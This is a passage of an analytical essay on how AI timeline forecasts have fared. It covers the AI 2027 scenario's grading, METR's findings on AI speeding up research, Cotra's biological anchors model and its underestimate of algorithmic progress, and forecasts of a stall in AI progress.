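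Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 is one of the boldest corporate forecasts, and it is nearly due. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of this at around 6%, using its own more precise definition. METR's November report also makes the forecast look doubtful. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of model training entirely by itself.

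Todd's rule is hard to extend to longer forecasts. If something predicted to take six months takes 18, the forecast was too short by a year, or by a factor of three. Adding a year to a five-year forecast of AGI gives six years, while tripling it gives 15. Nobody has enough old five-year forecasts with precise definitions to tell which correction is right.

### AI 2027 and the acceleration of 2026

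*AI 2027* gives specific dates for many of its predictions, so its authors can grade it as they go. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that quantitative measures were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a development the scenario expects in 20 months would take about 31. Todd reports that by August the group put the pace at 70–90%.

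The 65% figure combines measures that differ widely. In an exchange on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic noted that it mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data centre construction. Uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up the people developing it, had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Uplift is the most important measure for a scenario about AI taking over AI research. The AI Futures Project accepts that its estimate of uplift in early 2025 was too high. It made the estimate before METR published a study in which AI slowed programmers down.

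The scenario underestimated revenue. In the same exchange, its defenders replied that revenue had overtaken the prediction since the grading. According to Todd, the leading company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

Naam, using real research tasks, judges the scenario much more harshly. He finds that AI completes 80% of tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google, and about 16 minutes at OpenAI after he adjusts for ambiguous or impossible requests. By his calculation, the scenario overstated the length of such tasks more than a hundredfold. Some of that gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist in the same field might finish up to ten times faster. The scenario had also warned that benchmark times and real times could differ a lot. Even after allowing for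 the specialist's speed, a tenfold gap would remain. AI would need over a year to close it if task lengths doubled every four months, and Naam's data suggest that they are growing more slowly on real work.

Then, in November 2026, the group decided that it had been too cautious. Lifland and colleagues inferred an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 from METR's report, which would put Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the group's most aggressive forecast in August had given that speed-up less than a 4% chance.

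Whether this forecast missed is still unsettled. At the bottom of METR's range, total progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of that speedup, AI alone would have made progress about 1.2 times as fast, a result much less unlikely under the August model. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says that, after Anthropic's redactions, the report "is missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra, one of those most alarmed by the findings, agrees that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

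There had been some public warning. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report. The same article says METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration. The AI Futures Project seems to have overestimated AI's help with research in early 2025 and underestimated it in the summer of 2026. Errors in both directions are a better sign than errors in one, but they suggest that nobody can yet forecast the speed-up well, even three months ahead.

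### The biological anchors forecast

The best-known long-range forecast of AGI shows how a mostly sound model can give a bad date. In a 2020 report, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, how fast effective compute was growing, and when there would be enough. She estimated the amount needed by averaging several guesses based on biology, such as the computation in a human brain or in all of animal evolution. Her median date was in the 2050s.

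Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that most of the error in Cotra's forecast came from underestimating algorithmic progress. She was nearly right about spending and chip prices, which was impressive in 2020. But she expected better algorithms to make computation go 30% further each year, and Epoch AI's later data put the gain at about 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, she assumed effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

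Cotra had very little evidence about how quickly algorithms improve. Her main source was a study of image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet used up the easy ideas. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* mentions a 2022 paper that had already found a halving time of nine months.

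The table shows roughly how much depended on that input. It takes the distance to cover, which Scott Alexander describes as about twelve orders of magnitude, and divides it by different growth rates, starting from 2020. The first four rows keep Cotra's other inputs.

| Assumption about algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's 30% a year | 3.6× | 22 | 2042 |
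| Halving every 16 months | 4.7× | 18 | 2038 |
| Halving every 9 months | 7.0× | 14 | 2034 |
| 200% a year | 8.3× | 13 | 2033 |
| 200% a year, with the other inputs also corrected | 10.7× | 12 | 2032 |

This calculation is too simple to reproduce Cotra's own median, but it shows that correcting the one input removes most of the delay. A fuller recalculation, using a later version of the model by Tom Davidson, gives 2030. Cotra had written that, of her four main inputs, she spent the least time on algorithmic progress. She also used single values for inputs like this one, and the researcher Marius Hobbhahn argued that ranges would have made the model less overconfident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

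*Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* rejects this diagnosis and blames the whole method. Multiplying guesses works when each is off by about a factor of two, but not when one has no connection to reality. The evolution guess came mostly from counting the nervous systems of nematode worms, which the essay takes as a sign that the process for generating guesses had failed. Alexander answers that the extreme guesses cancelled out, and that using only the most plausible one would barely have changed the result. That answer defends the average, but it doesn't explain why anyone should trust a method that produced such extremes.

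A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that social pressure partly determined Cotra's forecast in advance. If she had used a higher figure for algorithms, she might have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. The commenter notes that she changed several inputs when she later moved her median to 2040, so she could have changed them earlier too. Alexander replies that she had used the only suitable study and that most of her other inputs proved right. This kind of pressure is very hard to test for, but forecasters in 2026 are equally at risk, because most of their friends and colleagues now expect early dates.

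AGI hasn't arrived, so events have tested the inputs to Cotra's model but not her forecast date. If progress stalls for long enough, her forecast of the 2050s could still prove roughly correct, for reasons unrelated to her model.

### What the record shows about a stall

Forecasters underestimated AI progress on dozens of benchmarks, but these misses count as only a few independent tests. Nearly all of them happened because developers kept finding ways to get more out of language models. There were at most two big surprises: larger models with better data in 2022, and training in reasoning from 2024.

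The forecasts also come from a period of rapid AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament couldn't beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend, and even the participants' median forecast didn't clearly beat it. Such an algorithm can't predict the end of a trend, so it does well until progress stops and then fails. Suppose one person gives AI progress a 5% chance of stopping each year and another gives it a 20% chance. Five years without a stop have a 77% chance on the first view and 33% on the second, so they favour the first by only 2.4 to 1.

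A few people forecast that AI progress would level off by a particular date, and so far their forecasts have done badly. Progress almost immediately passed the ceiling implied by the simple S-curve fitted to METR's data, and the plateau that some critics of language models expected by 2027 hasn't appeared. This record is a good reason to distrust claims that a stall is about to begin, particularly when they rest on the shape of a curve. These forecasters haven't been tested on how long a stall would last, because none has happened.

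Most of the questions also concern benchmarks, which are easy to score and on which developers try hard to improve. The record is more mixed outside benchmarks. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. Todd had written that most of the economy would "probably continue pretty much as normal for a while". But this result doesn't support forecasts of a stall, because the economy would also have looked normal if AI had progressed rapidly and businesses had been slow to use it.

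Accuracy over a year or two also doesn't show whose longer-run forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute divided the tournament's participants into four groups by accuracy and found no clear relationship between accuracy and views on risks up to 2100. The two sides may become easier to separate in 2030, when more of the tournament's questions come due. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The result will favour the experts by 9 to 1 if he does, but the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 if he doesn't. A negative result also won't show whether AI had stalled or had kept improving but fallen short of his standard.
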